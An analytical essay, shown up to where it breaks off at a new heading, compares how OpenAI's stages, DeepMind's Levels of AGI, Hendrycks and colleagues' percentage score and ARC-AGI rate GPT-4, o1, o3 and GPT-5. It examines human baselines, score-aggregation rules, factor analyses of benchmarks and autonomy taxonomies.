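The economist Tyler Cowen reached the opposite verdict when OpenAI released o3. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He advised readers to ask the model lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and suggested that he might know AGI when he saw it.

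Cowen's follow-up on Marginal Revolution, *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), gives more of an argument. He lists questions he thinks o3 answered better than human experts would, including why early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than late ones and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He admits o3 makes mistakes and that fairly simple questions can trick it. He says he doesn't mind if people prefer not to call it AGI, as long as they accept that it beats people on a very wide range of topics.

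That second version is much easier to defend. In it, he claims breadth and quality across many subjects, concedes the failures, and doesn't rely on the word AGI. But it is still one person's impression, based on questions he picked himself. Most of those questions reward wide reading and well-organized answers, which are language models' greatest strengths. Wide reading gives no advantage on ARC-AGI, where the released o3 did far worse.

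The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Cowen's argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025). He also criticized Cowen himself, complaining that Cowen rarely mentions prominent skeptics and recalling that Cowen had once posted, then deleted, a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had made up. The Bacon story is relevant because a person who rates a model by reading its answers has to notice when one is wrong, which is difficult when the answers are fluent and the subject is unfamiliar.

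Cowen and Chollet were also judging different models. In December, Chollet declined to call the o3 preview an AGI. Cowen was writing about the released version, which scored lower than the preview on ARC-AGI-1. The lower score doesn't refute Cowen, because the released o3 could see images and use tools, and those abilities may be what impressed him. ARC Prize did not change its mind after testing the released model, and its April post opens with "AGI remains unsolved."

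Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, took a position between the two. Quoted by Willison (2025), he says he doesn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 are AGI, given the problems with defining it, but that they can credibly be seen as a form of "Jagged AGI". He means that they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable in others that it often takes human expertise to find out where they can be trusted. Of the verdicts on o3, Mollick's fits the evidence best, since it accounts for both Cowen's good answers and the failed puzzles. But it doesn't place o3 on any scale, and almost any strong language model of the period would have earned the same label.

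### GPT-5

At a press briefing before GPT-5's release in August 2025, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", a phrase that CP24 (2025) and other outlets quoted. Windows Central quoted more of the sentence, in which Altman added that, by most people's definition of AGI, "we're still missing something quite important, or many things quite important." Reporters could therefore write that he had declared GPT-5 generally intelligent or that he had denied it was AGI, depending on which part they quoted. Semafor correctly reported the denial, and added that he called the model a significant step along the path to AGI.

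Altman said the missing ability was continual learning. GPT-5 doesn't keep learning from new things it finds after its release, and he felt that an AGI should. A user can still teach it something within a conversation, which is the in-context learning that impressed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, but this doesn't change the model itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same gap two months later. They gave GPT-5 an overall score of 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage. Their agreement with Altman is more informative than the overall scores because he was using his own idea of AGI, while they used a list of abilities taken from psychology. DeepMind's scheme also treats the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality.

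GPT-5 scored 57% in "Auto" mode, in which a router chooses the model. It might have scored differently if it had been set to reason about every question. Some sources give the score as 58%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), for example, attributes that number to Hendrycks and colleagues, but the ten domain scores they published add up to 57, so 57% is the figure to use.

OpenAI's own scale is harder to apply to GPT-5. Michelle Pokrass, who worked on the model, said at launch that it was particularly good at acting as an "agent" that handles computer tasks independently, according to CP24. Stage three of the scale is called "Agents", but a model can be good at such tasks without meeting the standard for that stage, and Pokrass did not claim in that remark that GPT-5 met it.

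DeepMind's scheme doesn't give GPT-5 a clear rating either. The September 2025 revision by Morris and colleagues, published seven weeks after GPT-5, still lists Competent AGI as not achieved. Taken literally, that would put GPT-5 at Emerging or below. But o1, o3 and GPT-5 don't appear in the main discussion. It is more likely that nobody updated the entry than that DeepMind assessed GPT-5 and decided it fell short of Competent.

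There is some reason to think a new assessment would have been closer. Morris and colleagues named mathematics and factual accuracy as the two weak areas in 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, compared with four out of ten for GPT-4. Semafor reported that OpenAI also claimed GPT-5 was less prone to being confidently wrong. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 matched the median skilled adult on most tasks, but it does mean that the reasons DeepMind gave in 2023 can't simply be carried over to 2025.

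### Most of the table is empty

Set against the three main schemes, the four models have surprisingly few placements. A blank cell means that there is no known published placement.

| Model | OpenAI's five stages | DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Stage 1, as part of a rating of the whole company | Emerging AGI, as one of the frontier models of 2023 | 27% |
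| o1 | Beginning of stage 2, then "clearly" stage 2 | | |
| o3 | | | |
| GPT-5 | | | 57% |

Seven of the twelve cells are blank, including the whole row for o3, even though the best-known claim of the period that AGI had arrived was about o3. Two of the five filled cells, both for GPT-4, are inferred from a rating of something broader.

These gaps limit what can be concluded from comparing the schemes. GPT-4 is the only model rated, even indirectly, on all three. Checking whether two schemes agree about progress requires at least two models rated on both, and the table has no such pair. OpenAI's scale places o1 above GPT-4, and the percentage score places GPT-5 above GPT-4. Whether the percentage score would also place o1 above GPT-4, and by how much, is unknown.

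### What has overtaken these ratings

Newer systems have overtaken o3 on ARC-AGI-2, but no 2026 model has a known placement on any of the three level schemes. In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone who wants to compare a current model with GPT-5's 57% would have to run the tasks themselves.

ARC Prize has kept testing new models, so its results give a better idea of how much models have improved. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0%, while the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03% under tight limits on computing power, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*.

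ARC Prize has since moved to interactive tasks with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scores on these tasks are not directly comparable with o3's scores on the 2019 grid puzzles because the formats are so different.

The policy researcher Helen Toner wrote in 2026 that serious people had claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. She points out that one person may use "AGI" to mean o3 with tools, while another may mean an AI that could run civilization by itself.

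## Which people the model is compared with

Some of the disagreement between ratings comes from the phrase "human level", because the schemes have different humans in mind:

- DeepMind's Levels of AGI: an unskilled person at level 1, adults who have the relevant skill at levels 2 to 4, and every human at level 5.
- Hendrycks and colleagues' percentage score: a well-educated adult.
- OpenAI's stage two: a person with a doctorate and no tools.
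- A newer DeepMind framework, from 2026: adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma.
- The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles: members of the public whom ARC Prize recruited to try them.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out the newer DeepMind framework, which gives a system a profile across ten mental faculties instead of a level. It uses a different reference group from the Levels of AGI, even though Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both papers. Burnell and colleagues want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge that people mostly gain through schooling and in adulthood. Their sample would include many people who lack any given skill, whereas the Levels of AGI exclude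 them from level 2 up.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with a "well-educated adult", but they explain that a score of 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area they test, rather than anyone with a college degree. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, and full marks for algebra require solving competition problems. Most college graduates would lose points on both. Nobody has published a typical graduate's total, so we don't know how close GPT-5 came to it with its score of 57%.

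### How the choice changes a percentile

To see the size of the effect, suppose a system scores 95 on a test where adults with the relevant skill average 100 and all adults average 85. Suppose also that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

- Against skilled adults: (95 − 100) / 15 = −0.33, or about the 37th percentile.
- Against all adults: (95 − 85) / 15 = 0.67, or about the 75th percentile.

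The system scores well above the median adult but below the median skilled adult. Any score between 85 and 100 falls between the two medians. The choice of comparison group also matters above that range, since a score of 105 is at the 91st percentile of all adults but only the 63rd percentile of skilled adults.

Something similar happened with GPT-4 and the bar exam. OpenAI reported a score around the top 10% of test takers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* describes a challenge from a doctoral candidate at MIT, who put the model at about the 68th percentile. His estimates take the reported score of 297 and compare it with different groups of people:

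| GPT-4's score compared with | Estimated percentile |
|---|---|
| Test takers in February, many of whom had failed in July | near the 90th |
| Test takers in July | about the 68th |
| First-time test takers | about the 62nd |
| People who passed | about the 48th |

The researchers behind the original figure reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress. But if he is right, the exam no longer supports rating GPT-4 as an Expert on this task. GPT-4 just misses level 2, Competent, if only people who passed count as adults with the relevant skill, but reaches it if they include everyone who has finished law school and is sitting the exam for the first time.

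Morris and colleagues don't say how much skill a person needs to count as skilled. In their example of English writing, literacy and fluency are enough, which is a much lower standard than writing for a living. They also depart from their own rule when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better images than most people can draw. The rule calls for a comparison with people who draw well, which most people don't, and DALL-E 2 might do worse against them.

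### The gap between DeepMind's first two levels

The reference group changes between levels 1 and 2, so a system that is far better than a novice but slightly worse than the median practitioner fits neither level's description. Morris and colleagues keep it at level 1 until it meets the level 2 standard.

This makes Emerging a very wide level. Suppose an unskilled person would score 70 on the invented test. Emerging then covers about 30 points, from 70 to just under 100, or from about the 2nd percentile of skilled adults to almost the 50th. Competent covers 19 points, from 100 to 119, and Expert covers 16, from 119 to 135. Morris and colleagues put every general AI system they rated at Emerging, the widest of the three levels.

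The range of ability that counts as Emerging depends on the task. Nearly all adults can follow a simple conversation, so unskilled people do almost as well at it as skilled ones, and the range is narrow. A person who knows no Japanese can't translate a Japanese contract at all, so the range for that task is wide. A program that gets the gist of one sentence in five and a program almost as good as the median translator would both be Emerging.

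The Emerging AGI label is a poor measure of progress between models. If GPT-5 still falls short of the median skilled adult on most tasks, it is an Emerging AGI like GPT-4, even though Hendrycks and colleagues score it more than twice as high. An extra level at, say, the 20th percentile of skilled adults would separate many systems that now share the label.

### Skilled people or typical people

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd argues for comparing models with skilled people. He finds it uninteresting that a model can beat randomly selected humans, because employers hire specialists for most jobs. A law firm that wants a model to draft contracts, for example, will compare it with a lawyer rather than the average adult. Todd also cites a stricter standard from AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which has a milestone for an AI at least as good as top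 human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The argument for comparing models with typical people is that most people are intelligent without being specialists in most things. The median lawyer would do badly against the median chemist at chemistry and against the median translator at Japanese. DeepMind's Competent level requires a model to reach the 50th percentile of a different group of skilled people on each task, which no single person could do on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this problem, saying they don't want to measure a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know.

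*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* Comment arguing that AGI has arrived, also starts from ordinary human ability. Johnson summarizes its three tiers of evidence. The lowest tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think that the leading language models already meet the lower two tiers, and that demanding the superhuman one would be unfair because few humans meet it.

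They are right that a test of general intelligence shouldn't exclude nearly all of humanity, but their expert tier is weaker evidence than it looks. We can assume that a teenager who wins an olympiad medal also remembers last week and can organize a birthday party, but we can't assume the same of a model whose abilities are uneven. Todd thinks the models of early 2026 were worse than almost all humans at several things, including managing a project for more than a couple of days, dealing with someone trying to scam them, and learning from experience over long periods.

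If Todd is right about those tasks, models do worse on them than both skilled and typical adults, so the choice of comparison group doesn't affect the rating. It also doesn't matter for recalling facts across dozens of languages, where models beat everyone. The choice matters on tasks where a model is better than most people but worse than most practitioners. On those tasks, comparing the model with skilled people is the right way to predict what employers will do. Typical adults seem a fairer comparison for deciding whether a system is generally intelligent, since we don't ask people to match a specialist in every field before we call them intelligent.

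Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, rejects both options. He argues that people vary so much in culture, education and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, and he calls it a "sociological comparison". That is a good objection to the phrase on its own, but a rater can largely meet it by naming the people, the tasks and the conditions. Majumdar adds that human ability is fitted to a narrow range of tasks, so matching people wouldn't prove generality in any formal sense. This is a problem for a mathematical definition of AGI, but much less of one for a scheme that only compares AI systems with people.

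The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. A reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that an expert with pencil and paper is far more capable at mathematics than one without, and that software widens the gap further. OpenAI's stage two compares the model with a person who has a doctorate but no tools. This makes the standard easier to reach but less relevant to work, where almost everyone with a doctorate uses a computer. Morris and colleagues leave the question open but lean towards realistic comparisons. They would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the real alternative. Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI systems the same access to tools.

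### Measured baselines and assumed ones

Of the five, only the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come with results from people who took the same test. Even there, how well a system rates depends on which people it is compared with. A system that scored 80% would beat the recruited test-takers, who scored 66%, but fall well short of the 95% that Chollet expected of a smart person. At least two people solved each puzzle, but that doesn't mean any one person could solve them all.

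Neither DeepMind's Levels of AGI nor OpenAI's stage two has a measured human baseline. Morris and colleagues estimated the percentiles in Levels of AGI without testing anybody, and OpenAI's published definitions include no results from people with doctorates, the comparison group for stage two.

Hendrycks and colleagues take most of their human figures from other sources. For science and history they use the top grade on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and they note that this grade often corresponds to the 80th percentile of test takers or better. For some other tasks they use figures they label "human-level", such as 86% on a test of logical reasoning and an error rate of 5.83% in transcribing clear speech. The people who took each test become the reference group for that part of the score, whether or not they were well-educated adults.

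Other parts of the score have no numerical human baseline. A system earns points for speed by matching the average well-educated adult and points for fluency by matching the typical one. One fluency task is to list uses for a pencil in 60 seconds, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how many uses such an adult would list. Two graders could therefore score the same list differently because they have different adults in mind.

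Burnell and colleagues fairly criticize existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, but their own paper doesn't yet provide them, since the human scores in its charts are hypothetical. They propose testing a large sample of people, and note that the uncertainty of the top score in any sample is hard to estimate. This is a problem for DeepMind's level 5, which requires a system to outperform every human, because a system that beats everyone in the sample could still lose to someone outside it.

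When the human comparison group is small, one person can decide whether a model has reached the human level. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), five people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic test. Without help, one of them scored 84%, which beat the model's best result, while the other four averaged 57%. The researchers excluded the top scorer because their experiment needed participants who knew less than the model. That was reasonable for their purpose, but including this person would have raised the human average to about 62%.

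A rater can also recruit several separate groups. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, uses 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers, so readers can pick the comparison that suits their question. But each person in a group of 12 accounts for more than eight percentile points, so groups of that size can't reliably distinguish DeepMind's Expert level (90th percentile) from its Exceptional level (99th percentile).

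*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what developers should disclose about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had and what resources they could use. The standard doesn't cover AGI ratings, but a claim of human-level performance needs the same details. OpenAI's definition of stage two specifies a doctorate and rules out tools, but it doesn't give the subject of the doctorate, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* would require for a baseline of experts.

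## Which abilities count and how their scores are combined

Raters who compare a model with the same people can still disagree if they test different abilities or combine the results differently. The schemes do agree on leaving out physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch, and Morris and colleagues say physical abilities make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI.

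Their lists of mental abilities differ more. Morris and colleagues want a test of AGI to cover creativity, social intelligence and knowing when to ask for help. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate domain for any of these. They spread social skills over several domains. Working out what other people know or believe earns 2 points out of 100 under reasoning, and recognizing the emotion on a face is part of describing images. They also give 10 points to hearing, which Morris and colleagues don't include among their examples. OpenAI's stages don't mention memory or perception.

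### The ten domain scores

Hendrycks and colleagues publish a score out of 10 for each domain, which rests on people's grading of the tasks:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
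| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, and 19 of them came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It gained nothing in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. But it scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no sensible rule for combining the scores would rank GPT-4 above it. The rules do disagree about the size of the gap and about how far both models are from 100%:

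| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57% | 27% |
| Median | 50% | 25% |
| Generalized mean, exponent 0.5 | 49% | 15% |
| Coherence measure | 24% | 7% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |
| Domains with at least half marks | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the mean. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores in order of size. For GPT-5 these are 4 and 6, so the median is 5, and it would still be 5 if GPT-5's worst score were 3 instead of 0. The minimum depends only on the worst score. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero.

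Several of these rules belong to one family, the generalized mean. Write each domain score as a fraction between 0 and 1, call the fractions s₁ to s₁₀, and choose an exponent p:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

An exponent p of 1 gives the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity.

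With an exponent of 0.5, you take the square root of each score, average the roots, and square the average. GPT-5's roots average 0.70, which gives 49%, and GPT-4's average 0.39, which gives 15%. Compared with the ordinary mean, this lowers GPT-4's score more than GPT-5's, because GPT-4 has four zeros and GPT-5 has one. GPT-5 therefore scores more than three times as high as GPT-4, up from about twice as high with the ordinary mean.

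### Averaging over exponents

Fares Fourati's coherence measure, set out in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averages the generalized mean over exponents from −1 to 1 instead of using a single exponent. He reports about 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He started from the 58% version of GPT-5's total, but the ten published scores give about 23%.

Even with a range of exponents instead of a single one, the score depends heavily on the range chosen. For GPT-5, the results average about 45% over the positive exponents and about 1% over the negative ones, and the coherence measure is the midpoint between the two. If Fourati had stopped at 0 instead of −1, GPT-5 would have scored about 45%. He sets the limit at −1 because scores at lower exponents barely change as models progress, but GPT-5's result is already close to zero at −0.5.

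The collapse comes from one domain, long-term memory storage. Suppose GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 10 there instead of 0:

- Its mean would rise from 57% to 58%.
- Its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%.
- Its coherence measure would roughly double, to about 48%.

A second point would raise the geometric mean much less, from 49% to 52%. So under the stricter rules, the step from 0 to 1 in a single domain can affect the overall score more than all of GPT-5's gains in mathematics, reasoning and hearing. The published domain scores are whole points, so a model with a very slight ability to store memories could well receive a zero. Giving that first point so much weight would be reasonable if a zero meant that the ability was certainly and completely absent.

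The formula also doesn't work for negative exponents if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. This choice has a large effect on the final result, although he describes the number as small enough not to affect the scores, which is true of the nonzero ones. If you replace GPT-5's zero with 1% of full marks instead, its coherence measure rises to about 36%. You can't tell from the published scores whether one millionth or 1% is closer to the truth.

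Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other tests. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and GPT-5 set to high reasoning scored about 10%, both closer to his 24% for GPT-5 than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning test, which is close to his 7%. This is weak evidence, because a test's designers decide how hard it is, so there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match. He also compares each model with a different test, and with enough tests to choose from, almost any number would match one of them.

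### Whether strengths should offset weaknesses

The argument against letting high scores offset low ones is that abilities depend on one another. If a model can't store new memories, its users have to supply the same background in every conversation, however good the model is at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument when they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, though this fits poorly with their own rule of adding up the scores.

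Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how developers work around weak abilities, which is the best evidence for letting strong abilities partly offset weak ones. A long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) can partly replace long-term memory, because users can paste in the documents or code the model needs. A search tool can make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the underlying weakness. A long context window, they say, takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information. It may still be good enough for many shorter tasks, so how far one ability can replace another depends on the task.

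The stricter rules also give implausible results for people. A blind adult with full marks in the other nine domains would have a geometric mean of zero, as GPT-4 does. Most people would call that adult generally intelligent, and the ordinary mean of 90% seems much more accurate. The geometric mean treats a zero for vision the same as a zero for long-term memory storage, which is more serious because someone who could never form a new memory would need constant help.

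Another problem is that the result depends on how finely a rater divides the abilities. Fourati also tries the geometric mean inside each domain, keeping the original weights of the individual skills. GPT-5's reasoning score then falls from 70% to 19% because it scores zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and is worth only 1 of the domain's 10 points. Its hearing score falls from 60% to about 1% because of zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing speech sounds. Fourati concludes that even his 24% is optimistic, but the calculation is better evidence against using the geometric mean, because a model has more chances to score zero when a rater lists more skills separately.

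The choice of percentage rule doesn't affect whether GPT-5 is an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The definition requires 100%, and a system with full marks in every domain gets 100% under all the rules. The choice can change the scores only of systems that fall short.

For those systems, a better rule might be to set a minimum for the few abilities that nothing else can replace and average the rest. Long-term memory storage is the obvious candidate for a minimum. GPT-5 would fail that rule whatever its total score, while the blind adult would pass.

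### Whether equal weights are justified

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10 points to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. With equal weights, how much an ability counts depends on how the domains are divided. Memory covers three of the ten domains and is worth 30 points, while on-the-spot reasoning is worth 10. If the two long-term memory domains counted as one, GPT-5 would score 61% and GPT-4 would score 28%.

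The weights inside the domains differ. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as musical judgement, while transcribing speech is worth 4. Someone who wants to know whether a model can run a project would surely give planning more weight than transcription.

If each domain could be worth anywhere from 5 to 15 points instead of an equal share, with the total still 100, GPT-5's score would range from about 44% to 71% and GPT-4's from about 16% to 39%. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 under any of these weights, but whether it is more than halfway to a full score depends on which weights are used.

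### Whether human abilities are the right categories for AI

The ten domains come from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding abilities that several tests measure. Psychologists give many tests to many people and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on another, a single verbal ability may explain both results. Researchers can apply the same method to AI models' benchmark scores.

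In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, because developers rarely run old tests on new models or new tests on old ones. His main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: one of general knowledge, two of mathematics, one of coding and one of graduate-level science.

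A single component explained 90% of the variation in those scores, compared with 40–60% typically in tests on people. Part of the 90% arises because later models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the component still explained 77%.

He also found that the component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer thinks that models became more specialized as companies stopped building them in the same way. That is plausible, but seven models per period is very few, and his statistical test did not confirm a second factor in either period. He treats the evidence for one as suggestive.

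Krakauer's analysis also produces a scale on which the weakest of his 19 models scores 0 and the strongest scores 100. GPT-4 scores 58, and the preview version of o1, the strongest, scores 100. These scores only place each model relative to the others in the group, so they are not comparable with GPT-4's 27%.

Larger samples also show a strong general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard, each with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. The first component explained 79.4% of the variation, and the standard test found only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both studies use scores from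 the same leaderboard operator, Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

Zhu then tried to predict each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. Three factors predicted the missing scores slightly better than one did, but one factor did better with a different type of prediction method. So a single number seems to lose some information even when one factor is enough by the standard test.

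Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *AI Cartography* with more than 4,000 openly available models. They settled on a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They warn that two models can have the same total score for different reasons, since the total mixes general ability with whatever is specific to each test.

These results give only limited support for rating a model with one number, because a strong general factor is compatible with a jagged profile. First, the core tests in Krakauer's study cover knowledge, mathematics, science and code, but not vision, hearing or long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 scored zero. Second, factor analysis uses only differences between models, so if every model scores zero for storing memories, the analysis can't detect that ability.

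The psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested the human categories more directly in a 2024 study of 591 models and twelve benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they expected to find four factors from the human theory: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and subject knowledge. In their final statistical model, reading and writing had merged with subject knowledge, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation.

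If general knowledge is really the same ability as reading and writing in language models, the ten-domain score counts that ability twice. Merging the two domains and weighting the resulting nine equally would lower the scores only slightly, from 57% to 53% for GPT-5 and from 27% to 22% for GPT-4.

The objection also matters less than it first appears because Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with an educated adult, so their list only has to cover what such an adult can do, even if abilities cluster differently in language models. The factor studies give a stronger reason to be cautious about the total score than to reject the list.

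### DeepMind's "most tasks" rule

DeepMind's scheme counts tasks instead of averaging scores. Morris and colleagues do not specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most tasks", and they mention 90% only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set.

Counting limits the damage that one zero can do, since a complete failure costs no more than a near miss. It also ignores improvement that doesn't cross the line. The ten domain scores give a rough idea of how such a rule works, if half marks count as a pass. GPT-5 passes in five domains, which is not quite most of them. One more point in working memory, memory retrieval or vision would give it a sixth pass and a majority. Under a 90% rule, it would need four more passes. (Half marks are only a stand-in for DeepMind's comparison with skilled adults.)

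The count also depends on who chooses the tasks. A list with five separate mathematics tasks would help GPT-5 more than a list with one. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If testers add tasks that a model fails, its share of tasks passed will fall even though the model hasn't changed.

Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required. If learning were required, GPT-5 could be rated below Competent however many other tasks it passed, unless learning within a single conversation counted.

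### The order of OpenAI's stages

OpenAI's scale has no rule for combining scores. Each of its five stages is defined by one kind of activity, from conversing to doing the work of an organization. Numbering the stages assumes that systems will master these activities in that order.

There is little reason to expect AI systems to reach the stages in order. The protein-structure program AlphaFold helps scientists make discoveries but can't hold a conversation, so it arguably fits stage four, AI that can aid in invention, without having passed stage one. A language model could suggest a useful invention but be unable to work alone for several days, which would put it at stage four but not stage three. Many people also work independently for days but can't solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate.

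A rater could give such a system the highest stage it reaches, which would put AlphaFold at stage four, or require every earlier stage as well, which would leave AlphaFold off the scale. The published definitions don't include a rule for choosing between these. OpenAI could reply that the scale is for general-purpose models like its own, which excludes AlphaFold, but that wouldn't settle how to rate the language model that invents without working alone.

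Critics also object that the top stages describe superintelligence, although OpenAI presented the scale as a measure of progress toward human-level AI. A system that could do the work of a large company would far exceed any one person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one form of superintelligence as a system that combines many lesser intelligences to get superior results, and an AI organization could fit that description.

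The objection is right about a large research company but not about every organization. A grocery store or taxi firm can run well without exceptional people. Several copies of an ordinarily capable AI might be able to run one, even if each copy were no better than Competent on DeepMind's scale. The same system could therefore rank at the top of OpenAI's scale and at level 2 of DeepMind's.

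## Whether the rating is of a model, a product or a way of using it

A company can use one language model in a chat window, a coding assistant that asks before it runs a command, and an agent that works overnight unsupervised. The model has the same abilities in all three, but how much it does without a person deciding or approving varies widely, so it can be rated at several autonomy levels at once. Capability ratings have a related problem, because the software around a model can change its test scores substantially.

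### DeepMind's autonomy table

Morris and colleagues pair each of their autonomy levels with the capability levels that "unlock" it, meaning that people could successfully deploy and adopt a system in that role. They call some pairings possible and others likely. "Virtuoso" in the table is their original name for the Exceptional level:

| Autonomy level | Example | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
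| 1: Tool | a grammar checker | Emerging Narrow AI | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | a language model that summarizes documents | Competent Narrow AI | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | a chess program that a player trains with | Emerging AGI | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | a system that advances scientific discovery, as in protein folding | Virtuoso Narrow AI | Expert AGI |
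| 5: Agent | an autonomous personal assistant, "not yet unlocked" | | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

A narrow system generally needs a higher capability level than a general one to fill the same role. For example, an Emerging AGI is likely to work as a consultant, while a narrow system has to be Expert. Morris and colleagues attribute this to general systems being uneven, since their strongest skills may allow higher autonomy on the tasks that use them. The table therefore doesn't set a firm limit on how autonomously people can use a given model.

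The pairings are also predictions, and capability alone may not make them come true. Morris and colleagues say the top three roles may work well only if the system has other skills, such as knowing when to ask a person for help and working out what people think.

The protein-folding example is an odd fit for level 4, where the AI drives the work while people guide it. A scientist who gives AlphaFold an amino-acid sequence and gets back a predicted structure is still driving the work, which sounds more like level 1 or 2. The example seems to be there because such programs are so good at their task, which is a matter of capability.

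### Two other ways to measure autonomy

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five user roles with a single request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

1. Operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked.
2. Collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over at any time.
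3. Consultant: the agent does the work and asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can comment but can't take over.
4. Approver: the agent asks only for things like passwords, or for a yes or no on the format of the report.
5. Observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity logs and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, use a different measure. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how far the model controls the program it runs in:

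- Simple processor: the program prints the model's output, which has no effect on what the program does next.
- Router: the model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
- Tool call: the model chooses a function and the inputs to give it.
- Multi-step agent: the model decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
- Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

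### One model in three set-ups

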